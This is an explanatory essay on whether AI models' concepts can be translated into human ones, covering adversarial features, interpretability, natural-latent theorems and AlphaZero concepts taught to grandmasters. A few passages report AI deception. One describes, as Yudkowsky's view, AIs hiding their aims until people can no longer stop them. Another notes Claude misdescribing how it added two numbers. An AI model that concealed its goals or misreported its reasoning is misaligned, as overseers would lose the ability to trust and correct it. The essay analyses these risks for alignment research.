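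A real pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily hard to understand. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) considers whether people miss these patterns because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't grasp something spread so widely over an image. Poor eyesight wouldn't make a concept alien, since people can't hear ultrasound but still understand it and build instruments that detect it.

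AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol is the best-known example from a stronger system. AlphaGo won the game and the match. Hewitt and colleagues may be right that the move came from an unfamiliar pattern, but search could also explain it. AlphaGo combined its networks' evaluations of positions with a search through many possible continuations, and a person who could search as far might have found the move with ordinary concepts. A surprising action is weak evidence of an unfamiliar concept until someone has examined how the system produced it.

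### What training rewards

Standard training adjusts a classifier to get more labels right, regardless of which features it uses. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

A variant of their experiment tested whether networks will use invisible patterns when visible ones would also work. The wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labelled a "cat" and every cat a "ship", for example. A network that learned only to label whatever looks like a dog a "cat", and so on, would have done well in training but got almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The networks were right on 43.7% of ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10 and 64.4% from restricted ImageNet, so they had picked up the invisible patterns.

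Developers can change what training rewards, so it is possible in principle to keep a model to features that people can see, but one attempt only partly succeeded. Ilyas and colleagues built a set of images that contained mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small alterations. Networks trained in the ordinary way on this set resisted such alterations fairly well but were less accurate on natural images. Li and colleagues later found that much of the resistance disappeared under stronger attacks or other training methods.

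Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a model relies on fragile features, explanations of the model can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to it. This is a smaller version of the worry about AI assistants, though it depends on the assumption that people couldn't learn to understand the features with help.

### How far imitation keeps models close to people

A language model starts by learning to predict human text, and it can't do this well without representing many human concepts. Developers then train it on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. The reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on which concepts the model used to reach it. The Go program AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and became stronger.

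The opposing view, which Hewitt and colleagues call "automatic convergence", is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models grow. In a few years, models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry, code and emails, and they seemed to share more concepts with humans as they improved. If the trend continues, the remaining differences should disappear.

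Hewitt and colleagues reply that small, apparently meaningless changes to a prompt can still alter a model's answer drastically, and that nobody has worked out how to reason about why. They also argue that the gap between human and machine concepts could well narrow while machines are catching up with people, but is likely to widen once machines surpass them, because those machines will do things people don't yet know how to do.

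Their reply shows that a trend up to human ability is a poor guide to what happens beyond it, but not that the gap will widen. Sensitivity to meaningless changes may be a bug rather than a sign of an unfamiliar concept. A system can also outperform people without having different concepts. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, using methods a person could carry out by hand. A model might likewise surpass people because it is faster, remembers more or searches further.

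Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks, expected models to become easier to interpret at first and then harder. Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) after long discussions with Olah, who confirmed that the description was accurate.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* graphs how easy models are to interpret against how strong they are. The simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because, Olah thinks, they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled approximations instead. With more capacity, the concepts become crisp. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached roughly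 human ability, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

Olah based the rise in the curve on his experience with image classifiers, but the fall was conjecture. In the discussion below evhub's essay, someone asked him where AlphaGo Zero would go on the graph, and he replied that he could offer only "wild speculation" without examining it. He supposed that it had abstractions Go players lacked, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected concepts in this part of the curve to be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them, but to take more and more work to understand. Most of what Olah calls alien would therefore count as reachable under the stricter definition. He also accepted that his approach might fail on very large models, or on models that plan or learn by trial and error, but he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought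 it impossible to understand vision models.

Hubinger suggested that the fall might disappear if AI systems helped the human overseer. That may be right, but the overseer would have to rely on those systems to explain things honestly, and the gap between human and AI concepts makes their explanations doubtful.

Daniel Filan, reviewing the essay about a year later, did not think the evidence for the curve was strong. He wrote that classifiers seemed to use concepts close to human ones, but that it was hard to be confident about these concepts without knowing how a network constructs them. A system might also use simple concepts that are hard to recover from its internal activity, just as neuroscientists struggle to read ordinary human concepts from a brain. Go players had learned a good deal from watching programs play, but Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside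 one. Schut and others later found chess concepts in AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, which is the kind of result he was looking for.

Olah's observation about InceptionV1 also counts against the claim that human concepts come mainly from imitating human text. InceptionV1 and AlexNet both learned from photographs that people had labelled, not from written text. Since both had human labels, the labels can't easily explain why InceptionV1, the stronger network, had the clearer concepts. The photographs themselves may be part of the reason networks learn human concepts, and training on outcomes wouldn't remove that influence. Such training also usually starts with a network already trained on human text, and reusing that network's concepts may be easier than replacing them. To establish how much training on outcomes changes a model's concepts, researchers would have to measure them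 before and after.

### Where a model's concepts might go

People usually picture a severe mismatch as a model with a deeper physics than ours, such as one that represents the world as vibrating strings where today's physicists use particles. Christiano and colleagues doubt that a mismatch would take this form. They add that it would be one of the easier ones to deal with, because scientists could track how the new structures make up the old ones, and a training penalty would have a relatively good chance of selecting the right translation.

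A model might instead use higher-level abstractions that people lack, like the AI that forecasts society without reference to anyone's beliefs or wants. Some economic forecasting already works a little like this. An economist can predict inflation from a few aggregate quantities without representing individual shoppers. If an overseer asks whether a particular shopper can still afford bread, the forecast doesn't include the answer, so someone has to work it out.

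Christiano and colleagues guessed at what the "messy" mismatches they feared most might involve. A model's rules for how to think might be inseparable from its beliefs about particular things, or it might reason directly from a mass of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy of parts and wholes. They thought it possible that language models would become harder to understand as they reached and passed human ability. They also found more optimistic accounts plausible, but suspected that people who believed them might lack imagination.

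They were unsure how much all this matters. Matching a model's concepts to human ones would not be enough if the model contained a learning process or a planner of its own, which they treated as a separate difficulty. In 2021 they could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained to be solved in eliciting latent knowledge. (These figures are shares of the difficulty, not probabilities that a mismatch will occur.)

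### The extreme case

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* works out what would follow if mismatch were as bad as possible. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who wrote it, attributes this view to Yudkowsky and doesn't share it, though he gives about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

Developers might build AIs that are far better than people at achieving goals, and human concepts might have no faithful translation into the AIs' own, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside them. Such an AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not accurately represent what the words mean. If its goal were to keep humans around, it would preserve whatever matched its own concept of a human, and it might replace us with something that matched equally well and needed fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would at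 best find loose correlations with human concepts, and these would fail in new situations. More capable AIs would be stranger still, and they would have a reason to hide their aims until people could no longer stop them. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in such a world.

Wentworth says that assuming no translation exists is an oversimplification. He thinks Yudkowsky expects that a translation exists but is so long that developers would need great precision to build it into an AI. This makes a large difference to the argument, because better tools might make a long translation easier to work with but couldn't help if there were none.

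In a list of dangers that Wentworth quotes, Yudkowsky calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He is more measured in his comment on Wentworth's essay, where he expects some overlap in concepts that only predict the natural world, less in concepts about possible actions, and least in *reflective* concepts, which depend on the workings of the mind that uses them. "Appealing" is reflective in this sense, unlike "apple". He considers human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

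On this graded view, mismatch would affect some of the overseer's questions much more than others. "Is the diamond still in the vault?" is a question about the natural world, and it might remain translatable even if "Would we approve of this plan?" did not. Yudkowsky also guesses that more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about training. He doubts that current methods can reliably train an AI to pursue any goal its developers intend, even when a fairly short translation exists.

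### Models that already know our concepts

Today's language models seem to be an obvious counterexample, because they can explain what a diamond is, what counts as theft and why a burglar might leave a glass copy behind, and can apply these ideas to new cases. There is also a reason to expect stronger models to keep such concepts. According to one reply to Yudkowsky's comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a model that has to predict people, or anything people influence, will do better if it represents what they want.

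But a model can have a concept without using it to form its beliefs, like the toffee model that can predict what number people would give. A language model could, in principle, use some of our present concepts the way a historian of medicine uses the four humours, to help explain what a medieval physician did but not whether the patient recovered.

This reply is strong where people are mistaken or have no opinion. A model that predicts human text has to predict human errors, so when people are wrong it needs to represent what they would say separately from its own best estimate of the facts. The concepts it learns from text may also be fallible in the way ours are. People call a good enough glass copy a diamond, so a model that predicts their words has to represent both what passes for a diamond and what is one. In one small, real case, Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59 by describing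 a human method, though it had used a different one.

For everyday matters, the reply describes only a possibility. If a human concept already predicts well, a second set of concepts for the same facts would take up capacity and might not help the model. A person or a machine predicting whether a thief will get through a door would find it useful to know whether the door is locked. The evidence for machine-only concepts comes largely from image classifiers and board games, and it does not establish that language models form most of their ordinary beliefs using concepts unfamiliar to humans.

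A model could use a word fluently whether it relies on the human concept to predict the world or only to talk to us. A better test than fluency would be to alter the model's internal representation of the concept and see what changes. If its forecasts change along with its answers, the model was using the concept to predict. If only its answers change, it may have been using the concept just to talk to us.

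## The case that different minds arrive at shared concepts

People and machines have to predict the same world. If only a few ways of summarising it work well, a model that gets better at prediction should start using them, and people should already use many of them. Researchers who hold this view accept that models will find some patterns people have missed, but they expect most human concepts to have counterparts in the models.

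Wentworth gave the view its best-known form, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps only the information useful for predicting other things. For example, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, you only need to know the gear's angle. Wentworth expects most physical systems to have a short summary of everything about them that is relevant to distant parts of the world. He also expects these summaries to be the concepts people ordinarily use, and a wide variety of minds to learn them. He regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical.

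Chaos is one reason to expect short summaries of physical systems. When elastic balls bounce around in a closed box, tiny errors in our estimates of their starting positions grow until nobody can say where any ball is. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so only these remain useful for later predictions. The ideal gas law is also based on these quantities.

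Different minds would still need a reason to care about the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long exposition and critique of Wentworth's work by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because noise soon swamps their effects. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and they would matter to almost any other creature in the room, whatever it wanted. Human inventions can also be natural abstractions, and cars are probably as natural in this sense as trees.

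### What everyday learning suggests

Young children can learn a word from a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) infer in *Natural Latents* that a child must rule out nearly all possible meanings before hearing the word. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to divide 100 objects into those a new word covers and those it doesn't. Learning whether the word applies to one object gives at most one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. A child who started with no expectations would therefore need an answer for all 100 objects. A child who learns the word after three answers must have started with about eight serious candidates.

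How easy a concept is to teach depends on what the learner has already met. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an English speaker and a Chinese speaker can match their words for "horse" with one line in a dictionary, because both have already formed the concept. Explaining horses to people who have never seen one takes a long description of anatomy and behaviour. Hu also warns against treating concepts as fixed, since astronomers merged the morning star with the evening star and later stopped counting Pluto as a planet.

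A child's short list of candidates could come from the human brain as easily as from the world. People have much the same senses, bodies and learning machinery, so Erik and colleagues consider similarity between human minds only weak evidence about minds in general.

Machines make a better test. Erik and colleagues mention that researchers have found a concept of trees in image-generating networks and human chess concepts in AlphaZero. The chess result is stronger evidence because AlphaZero learned by playing itself, without human games to imitate. But people designed chess, and a shared set of rules may produce shared concepts more readily than an open world does.

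Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the hypothesis that different networks converge on similar representations. They add that engineers can merge separate networks into one that works. Merging is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers usually merge models fine-tuned from the same model, which would share concepts anyway.

### The same predictions from different insides

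Two minds can agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about what the world consists of. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing can't settle which, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. Quine argued that further questions wouldn't settle it either, because the linguist could keep any of these readings by changing the translation of other words, such as "same".

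Quine extended the point to whole theories in *On Empirically Equivalent Systems of the World* (1975), which poses the problem Wentworth and Lorell start from. He took one example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is infinite and solid bodies keep their size. In its rival, space is a finite sphere, and everything in it, including rulers and people, shrinks as it moves away from the centre, so nobody ever reaches the edge. Both theories predict the same measurements, and a fixed rule converts one theory's distances into the other's, so the difference is harmless. But Quine believed that our overall theory of the world also has rivals that fit all the same observations but that we would see no way to convert into our own.

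A predictor could forecast the SmartVault's video as well as a perfectly informed person does, yet use variables that bear no usable relation to that person's. Shared data and equal skill don't rule this out, so any guarantee that the predictor's variables can be translated into the person's has to come from some further property of the concepts themselves.

### When one agent's concepts determine another's

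Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Either could be a person or an AI. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph or the weather in two different weeks. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

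The theorem makes two assumptions. *Agreement on observables* means that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. *Mediation* means that each agent's latent fully explains the connection between the observations. For someone who knows the latent, X₁ is then no further help in predicting X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, meaning that earlier rolls help predict the next one only for someone who doesn't already know the bias.

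A latent is *redundant* if each observation alone determines its value, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant in a photograph, since a small patch of the bicycle's frame is enough to reveal it.

These definitions imply that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose either of two patches reveals whether the bicycle is red or blue, and Bob's latent mediates between the patches but does not determine the colour, leaving red and blue equally likely. Given Bob's latent, the patches are independent, so they would show different colours half the time, but they always match. If two independent quantities are always equal, neither can vary, so Bob's latent must determine the colour.

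Wentworth and Lorell call a latent *natural* if it both mediates and is redundant. Alice has her guarantee if her latent is natural. Her latent is then redundant, and Bob's mediates by assumption, so Bob's determines hers, however strange his is in other respects.

Naturality is also necessary for guaranteed translation. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. To guarantee translation in this case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally well use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, and a latent that is a function of each observation is redundant by definition. A concept without this property may still translate into a particular AI's concepts, but guaranteeing that requires further assumptions about the AI.

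Every mediator therefore contains at least the information in a natural latent, and no redundant variable contains more. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same observations, each latent determines the other, so the two latents differ only in how they label the values.

If Alice is a human overseer and Bob is a predictor, the theorem guarantees that a direct translator exists for each of the overseer's natural concepts. The roles can also be swapped. If a person's concepts fully explain a pair of observations, and the person predicts those observations as well as the model does, then any natural latent the model has for that pair is a function of the person's concepts.

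The theorem also suggests an answer to de Blanc's ontological crisis, in which a change of physics left an agent's temperature goal undefined. A safer definition of temperature would use whatever separate parts of the region have in common. Any later theory that predicted the same readings from those parts, and explained why the readings are correlated, would have to contain temperature in some form. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this test to check whether their concepts are likely to survive the next theory, as Newtonian gravity survives within general relativity. As a rough precedent, physicists gave up the theory that heat is a fluid but kept the concept of temperature.

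### Two small cases

In the simplest case, X₁ consists of two fair bits, S and N₁, and X₂ consists of S and N₂, with all three bits independent. S is redundant because it appears in both observations, and it mediates between them because nothing else connects them. An earlier essay, also titled *Natural Latents*, gives a more everyday example. Alice draws green and purple lines and sends Bob only the green ones, and Bob adds purple lines of his own, so the two pictures share only the green lines.

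Bob may have no variable for S. He might keep one variable for whether S and N₁ differ, and another for N₁. Neither reveals S on its own, but together they do. For example, if N₁ is 1 and the bits differ, S must be 0. If Bob threw N₁ away, he would know only whether the bits differ and could no longer work out S. But then his latent would no longer mediate between the observations, because they would still have a bit in common that it didn't account for.

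The second case has a fair hidden bit, Y, and each observation is a copy of it. An independent error flips each copy 10% of the time. Y mediates, because nothing connects the errors. To find out how nearly one copy fixes Y, we can use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty on which the toss of a fair coin has 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. For someone who has seen one copy, the entropy of Y is

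−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

So Y is not redundant, and Alice has no guarantee that her concept translates exactly into Bob's terms. Bob might use X₁ as his latent. It accounts for the connection between the copies as well as Y does, but it leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Y, so a question about the hidden bit has no exact translation for Bob. Alice can't fix this by choosing a different concept. All four combinations of the two copies can occur, so only a constant is exactly redundant, and because a constant doesn't mediate, no exact natural latent exists here.

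A fact comes closer to being natural as each part of the world contains more evidence of it. If each observation holds three independent copies of Y, one observation leaves about 0.138 bits of uncertainty about Y, and with five copies it leaves about 0.043 bits.

### Concepts that are nearly natural

Hardly any real concept meets the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. Let Λ be a latent that nearly mediates and Λ′ one that is nearly redundant. Write ε_med for the connection between the observations, in bits, that Λ leaves unexplained, and ε_red for the most uncertainty about Λ′ that either observation leaves. The uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is then limited:

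H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

(A comment on the paper, *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, reaches the same result with a few lines of algebra about entropy.)

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, and the median is nearly redundant because both batches usually give the same one. They may disagree when the bias is close to one half, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

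A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03. About 6% of the possible biases lie that close to one half, and for those the median has nearly 1 bit of uncertainty. By the general formula, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. Counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers this limit to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. With h bits of uncertainty, the best guess is right at least 2⁻ʰ of the time, so with 0.12 bits it is right at least 92% of the time.

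Temperature is the standard physical example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any chunk of moderate size gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant across chunks. Temperature also nearly mediates between well-separated chunks, because chaotic motion makes their detailed states almost independent given the temperature. The chunks must be large enough, since two molecules would provide very little information about the temperature, just as two single rolls of a die provide little information about a bias that would be clear from two batches of 500 rolls.

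These averages can mislead an overseer. If thieves take the diamond one night in a thousand, someone who knows nothing about tonight has only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether a theft will happen, because "no theft" is nearly always right. A translation that leaves up to 0.058 bits of uncertainty therefore guarantees nothing about thefts. The approximate theorem is most useful for concepts whose values vary often, but the events overseers most want to hear about tend to be rare.

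Concealment makes the guarantee harder to apply. On an ordinary night, the diamond's presence is highly redundant, since each camera shows it and a scale under the pedestal would too. If a thief fakes every camera feed, the feeds share only a picture of a diamond, and none reveals the theft. The theft leaves traces elsewhere, such as the weight of the thief's bag, and it might be natural over those traces. But the guarantee then requires the overseer and the predictor to agree in their forecasts about the bag, and successful concealment prevents that agreement.

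### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that both agents' latents mediate but does not show that training produces such latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer intuitions for why it might. A system that can pass along only limited information should favour the smallest sufficient variable, and one with unreliable inputs should favour facts it can confirm from several inputs. Before the 2025 theorem, Erik and colleagues noted that no result yet showed that many kinds of mind would learn the same abstractions, and they advised readers to judge the hypothesis mostly by intuition, examples and experiments. That advice still seems right, because a network that worked from a mass of correlations, as in the messy mismatches Christiano and colleagues fear, might have no neat latent to which the theorem could apply.

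Agreement on predictions is also a strong assumption, because two agents can come close to it and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel with a million random bits as input and a million bits as output. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a chance of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, or roughly one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, since 50 bits of evidence would persuade either agent of the other's theory. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second's is empty.

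One reader of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* replied that this may be appropriate, because a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the activity of the brain. The essay also offers a partial fix, which is to construct the latents differently. The two agents in the example then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. A similar limit holds in general, but it gets looser as the number of variables grows.

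The assumption that the agents agree in their predictions is weakest where people most need help overseeing a model, because a superhuman model predicts some things that people can't. But the agents need to agree only about the parts of the world in question, so the theorem still covers matters that people forecast as well as the model does, such as whether a locked door will open. It therefore supports shared concepts for everyday facts better than for the model's most advanced work.

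Two strong AIs with similar training may agree on many predictions that people can't make. Under the theorem, they could then share many concepts that people lack, so evidence that models resemble one another is not evidence that they resemble people.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into observations. Erik and colleagues consider two particles that are always both to the left or both to the right of some point. If we describe each particle by its position, we can tell from either one which side the other is on. A physicist could equally well record the pair's centre of mass and the distance between them, but then the shared information disappears. Both descriptions are common in physics, and nobody has a general method for choosing the right one.

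Even when two agents share a natural latent, it may not match any single human word. A gear's rotation speed, its temperature, and any weighted sum of the two can all be measured at many places on the gear, but people have words only for speed and temperature. The theorem covers all this shared information as a whole. The full hypothesis is that minds also divide the information in roughly the same way, and Erik and colleagues found no mathematical result that shows this. In the toffee example, a model's variables might contain everything needed to count the toffees, but the theorem wouldn't identify the grouping that people call a toffee.

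A translation may also take too much computation to carry out. In information theory, one variable can determine another no matter how hard the calculation is. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stored Alice's concept after scrambling it with such a function, his latent would completely determine hers, but nobody could convert it back. ARC's worry about the size and speed of a direct translator therefore remains even where the theorem applies.

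Reflective concepts, such as Yudkowsky's example of "easy to understand", depend on human minds, but they could still be natural for a model that predicts human behaviour. How easy people find a text affects how fast they read it, how many mistakes they make when they summarise it, and whether they finish it. A model that forecasts all of these well would have some use for a variable that connects them. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compares human values to the right answer to a mathematics problem, which helps in predicting students' mistakes. A model that never had to predict people would have no reason to learn reflective concepts.

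Finally, a model that has all of our natural concepts may also have others. The hypothesis, as Erik and colleagues describe it, includes the claim that any general-purpose mind can in principle learn every natural abstraction. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept but can learn it from a few examples. People might be able to learn the concepts of future AIs in the same way, though Erik and colleagues caution that larger minds may track things in more detail than ours can handle.

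### Whether a mind could be wholly untranslatable

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a mind that shares no concepts with us makes no sense. To count as a way of thinking about the world, an alien conceptual scheme would have to fit the world, and a scheme fits all the evidence if its statements are largely true. The alien scheme would therefore be largely true but untranslatable. Davidson objected that we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation. To explain what makes "Schnee ist weiss" true, for example, we say in our own language that snow is white. If we could not translate an alien's noises, we would have no grounds for calling them true or for calling them a language.

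Davidson made a separate argument about partial differences in concepts. If a ketch sails by and a companion calls it a yawl, which is a similar two-masted boat, he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently. We can interpret him only by assuming that most of his beliefs are true, which still leaves us some freedom to attribute the difference to his beliefs or to his concepts. An overseer faces the same choice when an AI assistant calls an empty vault "secure". The assistant may have a false belief or mean something different by "secure", and the overseer could tell which only by looking at many of its other answers.

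Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be things we could never conceive of. His example was people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can't understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. If they were the only people, both would still be true, and they would be wrong to think they could understand everything. Nagel saw no reason why there couldn't be other beings who understand things we never could.

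Davidson's main argument applies only to total mismatch. If he is right, we could never have grounds to credit a totally mismatched AI with beliefs. This would not protect the SmartVault's owner, because a network can choose actions that let a thief escape whether or not anyone credits it with beliefs. Nagel's example is about partial mismatch. His nine-year-olds share most everyday concepts with other people but can't grasp certain others. The example makes alien concepts in this report's sense seem possible, without showing that any AI has one. Neither philosopher's argument helps when a translation exists but is too long to use, which is the case that ARC's analysis of the human simulator depends on.

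## The case that people can learn a machine's concepts

Even if strong models develop concepts that people lack, people may be able to learn them. Learning a concept is usually much easier than inventing it. Mathematicians took centuries to develop zero and place value, but most ten-year-olds can use both. Researchers who take this view accept that there is a gap between human and machine concepts, and some expect it to widen, but they think teaching can close it, at least for the concepts that matter most.

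But schools teach only concepts that people invented and could therefore already understand, whereas a network may learn concepts in training that people can't understand. Defenders of the view therefore need either a general argument that people can understand any mind's concepts, or examples of people learning a machine's concepts.

### Explanatory Optimism

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi state the general claim in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* as the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, as long as the intelligence contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". This rules out alien concepts. The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour, so it allows a few such concepts.

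Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the complexity class undefined. They argue that research on the inner workings of networks depends on the weak form being true, because researchers can't explain a model to people who can't understand most of what it does. This dependence isn't evidence that the weak form is true, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for either form.

In the theory of computation, a universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. The physicist David Deutsch has suggested that people are universal in a similar way, and can understand anything that another mind can explain. If so, future AIs will have better memory, speed and attention than we do, but no concepts that we couldn't in principle understand. Notebooks, software and good explanations could make up the difference.

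The condition about time and memory matters a great deal. A network with 100 billion weights does roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. Someone who did one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need more than 3,000 years to produce one, and would still not know why the network produced it. The analogy with computers therefore supports the claim that a person could carry out a network's calculations, which is much weaker than the claim that a person could understand them. The strong principle avoids this problem by assuming that people also have concise explanations, but these may not exist, because the translation from a model's concepts may be enormously long.

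The weak principle has a further problem, since "most" of a model's behaviour may leave out the part an overseer cares about, such as a rare theft.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The strongest evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the self-taught program AlphaZero for ideas they could teach to leading players.

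Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines its search had considered and rejected. They assumed that the network represents the reason for the choice as a direction, so they looked for weights on its units that give the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step.

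Suppose three units have activities of 2, 5 and 1 after the chosen move, and 2, 3 and 4 after a rejected one. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so the second unit is enough to separate the two moves. The layer the researchers used most has 16,384 units, so many different sets of weights might work. They chose the set with the smallest total size, which tends to use few units and leave out irrelevant information.

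Schut and colleagues first tested this method on concepts that people already have. The directions that indicate which pieces are on the board ranked about 99% of new examples correctly. The figure was 92% for a collection of strategic themes and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Strengthening the direction for a strategic theme also made AlphaZero's network better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses such directions to choose moves.

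The researchers then tested which candidate concepts were teachable, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student. For each concept, they picked a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it to copy the final version's preferences on some examples, and tested it on others. They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that any improvement didn't just come from more training. Students learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

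The second test was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions of activity on AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions on human games. The test eliminated 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

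Because the researchers selected AlphaZero's concepts for being teachable, their study can show that people can learn some machine-only concepts, but not what share of them. The figure of about 2% does not measure that share. Some of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas, or patterns that applied to a single position, and others may have been real concepts that are hard to teach. Passing the test also meant only that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept.

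Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, along with part of its calculations but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

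| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study gives percentages, and these counts are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles.

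In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then retreated it to that square. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a terrible trade. The trade works because the pawn move has left Black's king exposed, and without that move White would be lost. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's idea clever after seeing it. The same player had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

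Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards, and Schut and colleagues concluded that the player probably hadn't learned the concept. Been Kim, one of the researchers, said in a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, that there were some concepts that none of the players learned. These may be beyond human players, but the players had only a few examples to learn from. According to Kim, coaches can spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching players of this strength one new thing.

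The results are encouraging but weak. Schut and colleagues describe no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The later puzzles differed from the earlier ones and may have been easier. The players may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as that it gives less weight to material than people do, rather than the particular concepts. But the scores may underestimate what they learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

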